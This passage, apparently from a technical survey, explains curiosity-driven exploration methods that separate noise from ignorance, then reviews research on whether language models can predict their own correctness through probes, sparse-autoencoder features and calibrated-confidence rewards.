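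A process need not be truly random to create this kind of trap. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a robot that seeks error and keeps running into a wall because it cannot predict how it will bounce. The bounce obeys the laws of mechanics, but it is effectively noise to the robot because predicting it would require perfect knowledge of the robot's body and the wall.

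### Progress within a region

An early system for measuring learning progress, which Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, describe before replacing it, had two learners. A predictor forecasts what the robot will sense after an action, and a meta-predictor forecasts the size of the predictor's error. If $\bar E(t)$ is the average error over the last 150 steps, learning progress is

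$$LP(t) = \bar E(t-150) - \bar E(t)$$

For each possible action, the robot uses the meta-predictor's forecast to estimate the resulting average error, then picks the action with the greatest expected progress.

This version rewards a robot for switching from an activity it predicts badly to one it predicts well. If its average error is 0.9 while it bumps into walls and 0.1 while it stands still in front of one, then stopping after a spell of bumping counts as progress of up to 0.8, even though the robot has learned nothing. Oudeyer and Kaplan expect such a robot to alternate between the two activities.

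Their remedy is to compare errors only between similar situations. The program divides the space of situations and actions into regions, splitting a region whenever it has collected 250 examples, and places each split so that outcomes within each side vary as little as possible. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past errors. The robot then goes to the region where the average error has recently fallen fastest. Standing still now counts as progress only if the robot predicts better than it did the last time it stood still. The robot also no longer needs the meta-predictor, because it assumes that a region's latest progress will continue.

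Oudeyer and colleagues tested this in 2007 on a simulated two-wheeled robot with a loudspeaker, which had to predict its distance from a toy. Sounds in one range of pitch made the toy move at random. A second range made it stop, so the distance depended on how the robot drove, and a third made it jump to the robot, so the distance was about zero. The robot had no information about these ranges at the start. It behaved randomly for about 250 steps, then concentrated on the pitches that brought the toy to it, and moved on to the pitches that stopped the toy once its predictions on the first task stopped improving. It rarely made the sounds that moved the toy at random.

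The robot's error on the stopped toy, the most complex part it could learn, levelled off about 2.6 times sooner than with random actions, averaged over 100 repetitions. But random actions did better at first, because the robot spent its early steps on the easy case. A robot that always chose the action with the highest expected error also did worse than the random one early on.

They then put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with one toy it could bite and another it could hit. In one run it mostly moved its head at first, then bit and hit in all directions, and only later bit and hit the right toys. Each run took hours, so Oudeyer and colleagues fitted a simulation to recorded data and ran it 200 times. The full sequence, from looking around to wrongly aimed and then well-aimed actions, appeared in 34 per cent of runs. The simulated robot had a period of successful biting in every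 run and of successful hitting in 78 per cent.

### A network that remembers how wrong it was

Regions worked for a robot with a few sensors but are hard to define for camera images. The method of Hou and colleagues brings back the meta-predictor as a neural network. A world model predicts the next observation, and an error model learns what the world model's error was before its latest update. The reward is the difference between that and the current error, both on a logarithmic scale:

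$$r = g(o,a) - \log(\text{current error})$$

g(o, a) is the error model's estimate of the earlier log error for observation o and action a. If the error model is accurate, the reward is log 0.25 − log 0.16 ≈ 0.45 for the learnable screen and zero for the static.

Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this reward is zero exactly when the world model has gained no information, and otherwise is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained. They call the reward a monotone indicator of information gain, but a lower bound does not establish that, because the reward could be large when the gain is small. Because of the logarithm, a drop in error from 0.0002 to 0.0001 earns 0.69, more than the drop from 0.25 to 0.16, so in a world with little noise the agent could linger over patterns it has nearly mastered.

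### Where learning progress fails

An agent has to estimate progress from errors that fluctuate. Suppose a region contains static with a variance of 1, and the predictor has learned its mean. The squared error averages 1, but measured progress would still stray from zero by about 0.3 over the short windows that Oudeyer and colleagues typically used (averages of 25 errors, taken 15 steps apart). Static can therefore look learnable for a while. Longer windows reduce the fluctuation, but the agent then takes longer to notice that it has stopped learning.

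An agent's error is high and not falling both on static and on a pattern it has not yet begun to learn. The agent can tell the two apart only by practising, so all these systems take some actions at random.

Learning progress also undervalues things that keep changing. An agent that tracks a slowly drifting quantity may do no better today than yesterday, but its error will grow if it stops observing that quantity. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (Linke, Ady and colleagues, 2019) compared 15 internal rewards on sets of simple learners that each estimated one number. In the basic test, two numbers were noisy, one drifted and one was constant. Rewards that required improvement could misdirect the agent when the numbers kept changing.

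Another approach rewards the amount of learning, measured by how much a learner's estimate changes on each visit. This fails if the learner always moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest observation. With noise of variance 1 and a fraction of 0.1, the estimate keeps moving by about 0.08 per visit indefinitely, so the agent keeps watching the noise. Linke and colleagues therefore used learners that reduce their step size when errors look random. In their experiments, rewarding change produced useful behaviour with these learners, but no reward did so consistently with learners that lacked this adjustment.

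### MAGELLAN

A language-model agent may have thousands of possible goals, far too many to build up a separate record of progress for each. MAGELLAN, the system of Gaven and colleagues, instead learns which goals are alike. A copy of the agent's language model reads a goal g, and a small network on top outputs C(g), the estimated probability that the agent will achieve it. Both train on the outcomes of recent attempts. The program also stores earlier versions of this estimator, so it can compare what the current version and one from N updates ago predict for the same goal:

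$$ALP(g) = \big|\,C_t(g) - C_{t-N}(g)\,\big|$$

Because a goal's score is the absolute value of the change in its estimate, the agent also returns to goals at which it is getting worse. A goal whose estimate has dropped from 0.9 to 0.7 scores as high as one whose estimate has risen by 0.2. At first the agent chooses every goal at random. The share of random choices then shrinks to one in five, and the agent chooses the rest of its goals in proportion to their scores.

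Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN in Little-Zoo, a text game in which the agent picks up objects and grows plants and animals. Of 25,000 goals, 80 per cent were impossible because a necessary object was missing, and only 0.1 per cent involved growing a carnivore. Among the methods that did not use groups of goals defined by experts, only MAGELLAN reached 90 per cent success in every category after 500,000 attempts. A method that used such groups learned faster, partly because the experts had put all the impossible goals into one group that it could easily discard.

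The MAGELLAN paper also compares estimated success rates with the true ones on goals the agents had never practised. The average gap was 0.11 for MAGELLAN, 0.09 for a method that used expert-defined groups of goals, and 0.53 for one that tracked each practised goal separately. MAGELLAN's gap ranged from 0.01 for picking up objects to 0.30 for growing carnivores. The separate tracker had a gap of 0.00 on carnivores, but only because it sets the estimated success rate to zero for every new goal and its agents never learned to grow carnivores.

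Little-Zoo is deterministic, so an impossible goal there always fails, unlike a noisy screen, which is unpredictable. The experiment shows that forecasts of progress can pick out rare learnable goals from a large set. It doesn't test them on goals that succeed at random, where using the absolute value of the change could mislead the agent, because an estimate that moved from 0.45 to 0.55 by chance would count as progress of 0.1. MAGELLAN also loses its advantage when no goal shows any progress. In one such test, the agent found new learnable goals sooner with the expert groups than with MAGELLAN.

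Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Curiosity and Metacognition*, credit MAGELLAN with the two core properties of metacognition, since it monitors the agent's skills and uses the result to control what the agent practises. (One of the chapter's writers, Oudeyer, also worked on MAGELLAN.)

### Disagreement among several models

Disagreement can reveal ignorance before any learning has taken place. The designer trains several networks from different random starting weights and rewards the agent for the variance of their predictions:

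$$r = \operatorname{Var}_i\big[f_i(s,a)\big]$$

Five networks that have not learned a pattern might predict the probability of "light" as 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, which gives a variance of 0.08. After training on enough static, they should all predict 0.5, which gives a variance of zero. Their predictions for static can still differ when they have trained on little of it, and training several networks takes more computation than training one.

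Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris (2026), in *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning*, set out what this variance measures. If Z says which model made the prediction, the total variance of an outcome Y for input x splits exactly into two parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x) = \mathbb{E}_Z\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid x,Z)\big] + \operatorname{Var}_Z\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,Z]\big)$$

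The first part is the average noise that the models predict, and the second is the disagreement between their mean predictions. Two models can predict the same mean and variance but have no possible outcome in common. Suppose one model predicts −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the other predicts 0 with probability 3/4, and −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each. Both predictions have mean 0 and variance 1, so the second part is zero.

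Mutual information detects this. It is the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual ones:

$$I(Y;Z\mid x) = H(Y\mid x) - \mathbb{E}_Z\big[H(Y\mid x,Z)\big]$$

In the example it is one bit, because a single outcome would show which of the two models was right. For continuous outcomes it is usually too hard to compute exactly, so Guilhoto and colleagues derived a computable lower bound. When they used the bound to choose training examples on three test problems, it matched or beat every alternative they tried.

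They also prove that the mutual information shrinks to zero as data accumulates, provided the models can represent the truth and training finds it. Models that are too simple can converge on the same wrong answer. For example, five straight lines fitted to plenty of data from a curve will nearly coincide and miss the curve in the same places.

Other methods also struggle to separate noise from ignorance. Guilhoto and colleagues cite a benchmark of several modern alternatives to ensembles in which estimates of noise and ignorance often had a rank correlation above 0.94. Some of that correlation could be real, since noisy data also takes longer to learn. But when the two estimates rank inputs almost identically, they are of little use for telling which inputs are worth studying.

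### Subtracting the noise

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, define ignorance in a way that includes errors on which all the models agree. DEUP stands for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction. Let R(f, x) be the expected loss of predictor f on input x, and A(x) the lowest expected loss that any predictor could have there. The ignorance is the excess:

$$ER(f,x) = R(f,x) - A(x)$$

An error predictor estimates R, and the program subtracts an estimate of the noise A to estimate the ignorance. In the earlier variance-head example, the noise variance was 4 and the main head was off by 3, so the expected squared error was 13 and the ignorance is 13 − 4 = 9. If five models were all off by 3 in the same direction, their disagreement would be zero and would not reveal this ignorance.

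The error predictor has to train on the main network's errors on new data. An agent that keeps learning can collect these errors without a separate test set, because it makes a prediction about each new example before training on it. But the recorded errors go out of date as the main network learns. DEUP therefore gives the error predictor extra inputs, such as the density of training examples near the current example and the variance of the main network's predictions. These change as data accumulates, so the error predictor can learn that errors are smaller in well-explored regions.

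The result then depends on the noise estimate. Without one, Lahlou and colleagues use the predicted error as an upper bound on ignorance, but an exploring agent that follows this bound would again be drawn to the noisy television. A variance head trained on the same errors cannot provide the noise estimate, because it would also learn to output 13 and the difference would be zero. Measuring the outcome several times for the same input would give a usable estimate, but many datasets have only one outcome per input.

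The method that subtracts estimated noise from prediction error, which did badly in the MountainCar table, uses a two-headed network. In another test by Hou and colleagues, an image of a zero was always followed by the same image, and an image of a one by a random digit from 2 to 9. The two-headed method took about 400 steps to stop rewarding either, and until then its rewards differed enough to draw an agent temporarily towards the random digits. Learning progress took about 150 steps and gave both similar rewards from the start.

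DEUP's definition also counts errors that the network may never be able to correct. If a small network watches a complicated but fully predictable screen, its excess loss stays high however long it watches, so an agent that seeks excess loss will keep watching. Lahlou and colleagues reply that a neural network's effective capacity grows with its training data, so some of this error is reducible. Still, when a network has reached its limit, DEUP correctly measures ignorance that more data can't reduce, and a measure of learning progress is needed to show that the agent is wasting its time.

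### Why ordinary training does not reveal ignorance

A simpler method would be to have the network output its ignorance directly, as a spread of possible probabilities of "yes" instead of a single one. The spread would be narrow when the network can estimate the probability well and wide when it cannot. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), Bengs and co-authors show that ordinary loss minimisation does not reward a network for making this spread match its actual ignorance.

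Suppose a network is trained with squared error, "yes" and "no" are equally common among questions that look alike to it, and each question comes with a single answer. The training program can either average the network's spread of probabilities and score that average, or score each probability separately and average the losses.

| Spread the network outputs | Loss of the average probability | Average of the losses |
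|---|---|---|
| Exactly 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.25 | 0.50 |

With the first loss, all three outputs score the same, so training doesn't favour the one that accurately reflects what the network knows. The second loss is lowest when the network expresses certainty that the probability is exactly 0.5, even after very little data. A penalty for narrow spreads would widen them, but the size of the penalty would then determine how much ignorance the network expressed. The *Pitfalls* paper similarly criticises most existing methods because their settings directly influence how much uncertainty they report.

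*Decoupled PFNs* (Bergna, Depeweg and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) proves a related result for continuous quantities. Even a perfect forecast of the next observation does not determine how much of the variance comes from noise and how much from ignorance. If a network correctly predicts a bell curve with variance 13, noise could contribute 4 and ignorance 9, or noise 12 and ignorance 1, or any other positive pair that adds up to 13. Finding the split requires further assumptions or a different kind of training data.

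### Two answers to one question

A network that predicts a single answer gives a probability of 0.5 to heads on a fair coin. It also gives 0.5 to the answer 1 when the answer is fixed at 0 or 1 but the network does not know which. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes these cases by training the network on pairs of independent answers to the same question, which it predicts together. For the coin, the probability of two heads is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. For the question with a fixed answer, both answers will be the same, so the network should give two ones a probability of 0.5.

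The difference between the chance of two ones and the square of the chance of one measures the ignorance. If the true probability of a one is p, two independent answers are both one with probability p². When the network cannot tell which of several values of p applies, it should predict the average of p², so

$$P(1,1) - P(1)^2 = \mathbb{E}[p^2] - \mathbb{E}[p]^2 = \operatorname{Var}(p)$$

The table adds a coin whose bias could equally well be anything from 0 to 1.

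| Case | P(1) | P(1,1) | Ignorance | Chance of a second one after a first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Coin of unknown bias | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Fixed but unknown answer | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The last column explains the paper's title. Seeing someone else's answer doesn't help a predictor that already knows the true probability, so only a predictor with something to learn gains by cheating.

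The measure also fits the earlier example of two equal groups, where "yes" is right 100 per cent of the time in one and 60 per cent in the other, and the predictor outputs 0.8 for everyone. The average of p² is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68, and 0.68 − 0.8² = 0.04. The squared loss fell by the same amount, from 0.16 to 0.12, once the predictor could distinguish the groups.

The usual cross-entropy loss is enough for training, because *Experts Don't Cheat* proves that if a network is calibrated at predicting pairs of answers, the ignorance computed from those predictions is calibrated too. Predicting pairs avoids the problem described in the *Pitfalls* paper because the second answer contains information that a single answer lacks. In a synthetic language task about the digits of π, Johnson and colleagues found that their method outperformed other ways of filtering a model's statements.

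The two answers must be independent, which is hard to guarantee. If the second answer in the training data merely copies the first, a fair coin gives two ones half the time and looks like a fixed fact. Text from the web could easily have this defect, because people there repeat one another. An exploring agent would have to return to exactly the same situation and repeat the same action to get a second outcome, which is possible in many simulators but seldom for a robot.

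### Several labels per input

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) extends the approach from two labels per input to k. It guarantees, without assumptions about the data distribution, that the predicted noise matches the true average noise over all inputs that receive the same prediction. It offers methods for training a new network and for correcting an existing one. Small values of k already give a meaningful split between noise and ignorance.

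This partly answers the *Pitfalls* result. A network can learn to express its ignorance faithfully by minimising a loss if the training data contain several independent labels for each input. Datasets with many human annotators meet this condition, as do datasets labelled by another model that can be sampled repeatedly, but most others don't.

The amount of data required also rises with the number of possible labels raised to the power k. With ten possible labels, that is 100 for pairs (k = 2) and 100,000 for groups of five (k = 5). And because the guarantee is about averages, the network can still be wrong on single inputs. For example, a network that predicts the same noise for clear and blurred photographs can be right on average even though it is wrong about both kinds.

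### Training on noise that someone put there

Synthetic data offer another way to supply the missing information. Bergna and colleagues work with prior-fitted networks, which train on a great many artificial problems and can then make predictions on a small new dataset without further training. A program generates each artificial problem by drawing a random function f and a noise level σ² that may vary with the input, and computing

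$$y = f(x) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}\big(0,\,\sigma^2(x)\big)$$

In real data only y is visible, but here f(x) and σ²(x) are also available. One head learns a probability distribution for the noiseless value f(x), and the spread of that distribution measures the network's ignorance. A second head learns the noise level. A third loss trains the two heads' combined output to forecast y accurately. The network's input contains only noisy observations, both in training and in use.

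Bergna and colleagues compared these networks with versions that started from the same weights and trained on the same artificial problems but predicted only y. The main test was tuning the settings of other machine-learning programs, where each trial gives a noisy score and the method must choose which settings to try next. When both versions started from the network TabICL, the one with separate heads came closer to the best settings on five of eight problems. Its average rank among eight methods was 2.50, against 3.62 for the other version. With another starting network, TabPFN, it came closer on only four of the eight.

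The gains were smaller on smooth test functions with little noise. When the networks chose which real examples to label, the version with separate heads had the lower error in seven of ten comparisons, but often by a tiny margin, such as 0.4772 against 0.4783 on California house prices. This is roughly what we would expect if telling ignorance from noise matters only where noise is large compared with ignorance.

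The heads learn to separate noise from ignorance as the generator defines them. The generator's noise always follows a bell curve, so if real noise behaves differently, the network may label some noise as ignorance or some ignorance as noise. Bergna and colleagues leave open the question of when the learned split can be trusted on real tasks.

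## Language models that predict whether they will be right

A classifier's output probabilities already provide a forecast of its loss, the self-entropy estimate. A language model's probabilities, however, apply to the next token, not to the truth of a whole answer. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of asking who the first US president was. A model can answer "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president", and it splits its probability between the two wordings, so a low probability for either is little evidence of uncertainty about the fact. The largest models were well calibrated on questions with lettered options, where each answer was a single token.

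To find a better signal for open questions, some researchers train an extra output or a probe to predict correctness, others look for features inside the model that already track what it can answer, and others train the model to state its confidence.

### A head for "I know"

Kadavath and colleagues attached an auxiliary head to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The head predicts P(IK), short for "probability that I know", the chance that the model will answer a given question correctly. It uses the activations at the last token of the question, before the model starts to answer.

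To obtain training targets, the researchers had the model answer each trivia question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the training set contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". The cross-entropy loss for that question is lowest when the head gives "I know" a probability of 2/3. Training changed the whole model along with the head, so the estimate was learned during training and is not evidence that the original model already had a usable one.

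The usual measure of such predictors is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen question that the model gets right than to one that it gets wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect predictor gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities, so it also penalises probabilities that are in the right order but too high or too low. Always predicting 0.5 gives a Brier score of 0.25.

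The largest model scored as follows, first when its head had trained only on trivia and then when it had trained on the first four tasks in the table:

| Task | AUROC, trivia only | Brier, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
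| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

The trivia head ranked arithmetic questions very well, but the probabilities it gave them were inaccurate, with a Brier score of 0.194 compared with 0.042 after training on arithmetic. On the last-word task it did much worse than always predicting 0.5, because it gave almost every question a low probability. A system that refused to answer below a threshold chosen on trivia would have refused nearly all of the last-word questions, including many it could answer.

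Although the head was trained only on bare questions, its P(IK) estimates also changed with information in the prompt. P(IK) was 18 per cent when the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78 per cent when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. For maths problems, showing more of a correct solution generally raised P(IK) further. Hints that led to a wrong answer were partly misleading but produced lower P(IK) than good hints, and hints copied from other problems lowered it.

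P(IK) estimates the chance that a model will answer correctly, which is not quite the same as whether it knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". A model that picks numbers from that range at random will be right about three times in four, so a perfect head would output about 0.75 even though the model is guessing. The head may also have learned how hard questions are in general, rather than what this model can answer.

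In a separate test, the researchers showed the model a question with one of its own answers and asked whether the answer was true or false. The probability the model assigned to "true" separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, and did so better when the prompt also showed several other answers from the model. But models tended to assign too high a probability to their own answers, and these probabilities were poorly calibrated unless the prompt contained worked examples.

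### Probes that read only the question

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. It leaves the network unchanged, so a successful probe shows that the activations already contained information about the property, but not that the network uses it.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, probed six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activations h at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and checked the answer. They then averaged the activations for questions the model got right, $\mu_{\text{true}}$, and for those it got wrong, $\mu_{\text{false}}$. The difference between the averages gives a direction w, and a new question's score is its position along that direction:

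$$w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here μ is the midpoint between the averages. With two activations instead of thousands, the averages might be (3, 1) for correct answers and (1, 1) for wrong ones. The direction is then (2, 0) and the midpoint (2, 1), so a question with activations (2.5, 4) scores 0.5, on the side of the correct answers. The second activation has no effect because its average is the same in both groups.

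They built the direction from trivia questions and tested it on other subjects. One comparison was a classifier that read only the question's text, in the form of a numerical summary from a separate model. Another was the confidence that the model stated when asked for a percentage. These are the AUROCs averaged over the six models:

| Test questions | Probe | Text classifier | Stated confidence |
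|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Maths word problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On trivia, the text classifier beat the probe for five of the six models, so the trivia results don't show that the activations contain anything the question's text lacks. The probe did better on new subjects. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the probe detects a genuine signal of the model's competence, while the text classifier relies on patterns peculiar to trivia. That is plausible, but the two also differ in method. The probe uses the difference between two averages, a very simple rule that may transfer better than the text classifier's logistic regression regardless of the input. Applying the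 same rule to the text summaries would have settled whether it explains the probe's advantage.

No method did well on maths word problems. When the researchers trained the probe on word problems instead of trivia, it did decently on new ones. The activations therefore do contain a signal for word problems, but in a different direction from the one for trivia. The directions learned from the smaller datasets were also mostly at right angles to each other, which suggests that some of them captured clues specific to one dataset.

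Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Correctness Is a Direction*, where they probed a question together with a proposed answer. In two of the three models they compared, the directions for correctness on science questions, school biology and common misconceptions were nearly at right angles. A direction learned from science questions worked on related school subjects but not on misconceptions. These findings call for some caution because the paper is also listed under a much less favourable title, *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

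Some of the six models in the 2025 study occasionally wrote "I don't know", although the prompt pressed them for an answer. The questions that led to this response had the lowest scores, below even those the models got wrong. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the correct answers with the highest scores included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The direction therefore seems to track something like confidence. But the study did not test whether altering the activations along this direction would make the model refuse to answer, so it showed only that the signal can be decoded from the activations.

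### How much of the signal is question difficulty?

Several papers from 2026 try to measure how much of a probe's success comes from recognising questions that would be hard for any model.

Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, studied 444 programming tasks graded by automatic tests. The model, Qwen3-4B, passed 40 per cent of them at its first attempt. A probe on the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any code, predicted whether the code would be correct with an AUROC of 0.881. Prompt length alone gave 0.657. To remove the effect of length, Di Cicco fitted a line that predicted each of the 2,560 activations from prompt length, subtracted the prediction and trained the probe on what remained. The AUROC dropped only to 0.842.

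Length is only one sign of difficulty, though. The tasks were graded easy, medium or hard, and a probe that could only tell these grades apart might also have scored well. The experiment did not control for this. It also cut off the model's code at 1,024 tokens, so the model may have failed some tasks simply because they needed a longer program.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) shows how much a probe's apparent success depends on what it is compared with. Models wrote conclusions from sets of premises, and the task was to predict before they answered whether they would be right. A classifier using four simple measures of difficulty, such as the number of premises and the length of the prompt, beat every probe when tested on data unlike its training data.

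Probes that read the activations after the answer had problems too. They seemed to predict correctness well when the researchers graded answers by keyword. Two strong language models then regraded the answers, and the share counted as strictly correct fell from 15.7 to 5.5 per cent. With these better labels, a classifier that used only surface features, such as the answer's length and completeness, beat the probes by 12 to 13 points for a 4-billion-parameter model. The models often failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, which a reader can recognise without the activations. The activations may still have contained more information, but this kind of test could not reveal it.

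*HARISSA* (2026), a study of models that run on a user's own device, compares a text classifier with probes at two points. These are the AUROCs:

| Questions | Text classifier | Probe before the answer | Probe after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.83 |
| Mixed reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

Much of a reasoning problem's difficulty is visible in the question, but the text of a medical question gives almost no clue, and success depends on whether the model has learned the relevant fact. The probe's score of 0.63 on the medical questions is low, but general difficulty is a less likely explanation for it. Most of the decodable information about medical answers appeared only after the model had produced them. *HARISSA* also trained the model to predict, after answering, whether it was correct, which made the later probe more accurate.

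Comparing two attempts at the same question is a cleaner way to control for question difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) does this with models that pass their activations through the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, before the model had committed to an answer, the activations added little to a forecast of correctness based on question difficulty, answer length and token confidence. But they could still help distinguish a attempt that would turn out right from an attempt at the same question that would turn out wrong. This suggests that the activations carry some information about how a particular attempt is going.

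Larger models may also look better at self-prediction than they are. In *What Am I Missing?* (2026), the Brier score of a correctness probe improved from 0.157 for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to 0.121 for one with 14 billion. But always predicting a model's average accuracy, p, gives a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.16 for a model that is right 80 per cent of the time and 0.12 for one that is right 86 per cent of the time. Higher accuracy alone could therefore produce a similar improvement.

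*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that a probe on a different model's activations often predicts whether a model will be right about as well as a probe on the model's own activations. *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same for whole models trained to predict correctness. Outside researchers can probe only models whose weights are public, so these results do not cover the strongest commercial models of 2026.

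### Features for known and unknown names

Probes find whatever their labels ask for. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, instead searched among features that a program had extracted from a model without any labels for correctness. Their tool was a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

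$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j(x)\,d_j$$

Here x is the list of activations at one token, $d_j$ is a direction in the dictionary, $a_j(x)$ is how strongly feature j is active, and b is a constant. At any given token, $a_j(x)$ is zero for most features.

The researchers asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the rest. For each kind of name, they scored every feature by taking the share of unknown names on which it was active and subtracting the share of known names. A feature active on 90 per cent of unknown names and 5 per cent of known ones would score 0.85. They kept the feature with the highest minimum score across the four kinds, and found a feature for known names in the same way.

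The resulting features responded to names of people, films and songs. In the smaller model, the known-name feature was active on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and the unknown-name feature was active on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The best features were in the middle layers. On 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended, the unknown-name features were more active and the known-name features were less active.

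These features came from the base model, which had trained only to predict text. The chat version had trained further to answer users, and also to refuse when it lacked information. To test whether it relied on the same features, Ferrando and colleagues added a multiple of one direction to its activations at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's instruction:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\,d_j$$

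Adding the unknown-name direction made the 2-billion-parameter model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. It also made the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it could make the model invent facts. The model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a fictional player, without intervention, but made up an answer when the known-name direction was added.

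The added directions were about twice as large as the activations, so they could have disrupted the model generally. To check for this, Ferrando and colleagues added randomly chosen features at the same strength. They also altered the model's weights so that no layer could write to the unknown-name direction, and refusals dropped sharply. This drop is stronger evidence that the model ordinarily uses the feature, because it came from removing a signal instead of adding an exaggerated one. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

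The interventions also suggested how the features work. When the model recalls a fact, internal components called attention heads in its later layers copy information from the name to the place where the answer will appear. These heads attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to known names, and adding the known-name direction increased it.

The features strongly affected whether the model refused to answer, but had much less influence on what it reported about its own knowledge. When asked if it was sure it knew a player or film, the model leaned towards "yes" even for names it did not know. Adding either feature's direction shifted this answer in the expected way, but only slightly.

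A name can be familiar to a model that lacks the fact needed to answer a question about it, so Ferrando and colleagues also looked for features that predict errors on questions the chat model tried to answer. The best such feature in an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model reached an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it is active on phrases such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". It appears to represent the general idea of something being unknown, regardless of who lacks the information. Ferrando and colleagues showed that the feature predicts errors, but not that it causes any behaviour.

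### Declining by default

In 2025, Anthropic described a related circuit in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a conversation with a user, features that represent "can't answer" are active by default, and features for familiar people or topics suppress them, which lets the model answer.

They illustrated this with two questions about which sport a person plays. For Michael Jordan, features linked to his name activate "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model outputs "Basketball". For Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, and the model outputs an apology that it has no record of such a sportsman.

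When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they weakened those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words that suggested doubt, such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make it refuse to answer about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the circuit is probably only part of the mechanism.

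The circuit helps explain one kind of invented answer. The model was asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and it named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of its "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer. It declined without intervention when asked the same question about a less famous researcher.

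In this case the signal indicated that the model had often encountered Karpathy's name, and the model used it as evidence that it could name one of his papers. The "Michael Joordan" feature in Gemma has the same limitation, because Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model could recall a few facts about it, whether or not it could answer the question at hand. Still, the interventions in both models go further than any of the probing results by showing that an internal signal of familiarity helps cause refusals and invented answers. The features for known and unknown names also arose without training the model to predict its own correctness, although chat training taught it to refuse.

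### Rewarding accurate confidence

Under the usual reward for correct final answers, a lucky guess earns as much as a justified answer, and the model's stated confidence makes no difference. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence q between 0 and 1 after each answer, and subtracted a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the chance of being right is p, the average reward is

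$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-p) - (q-p)^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

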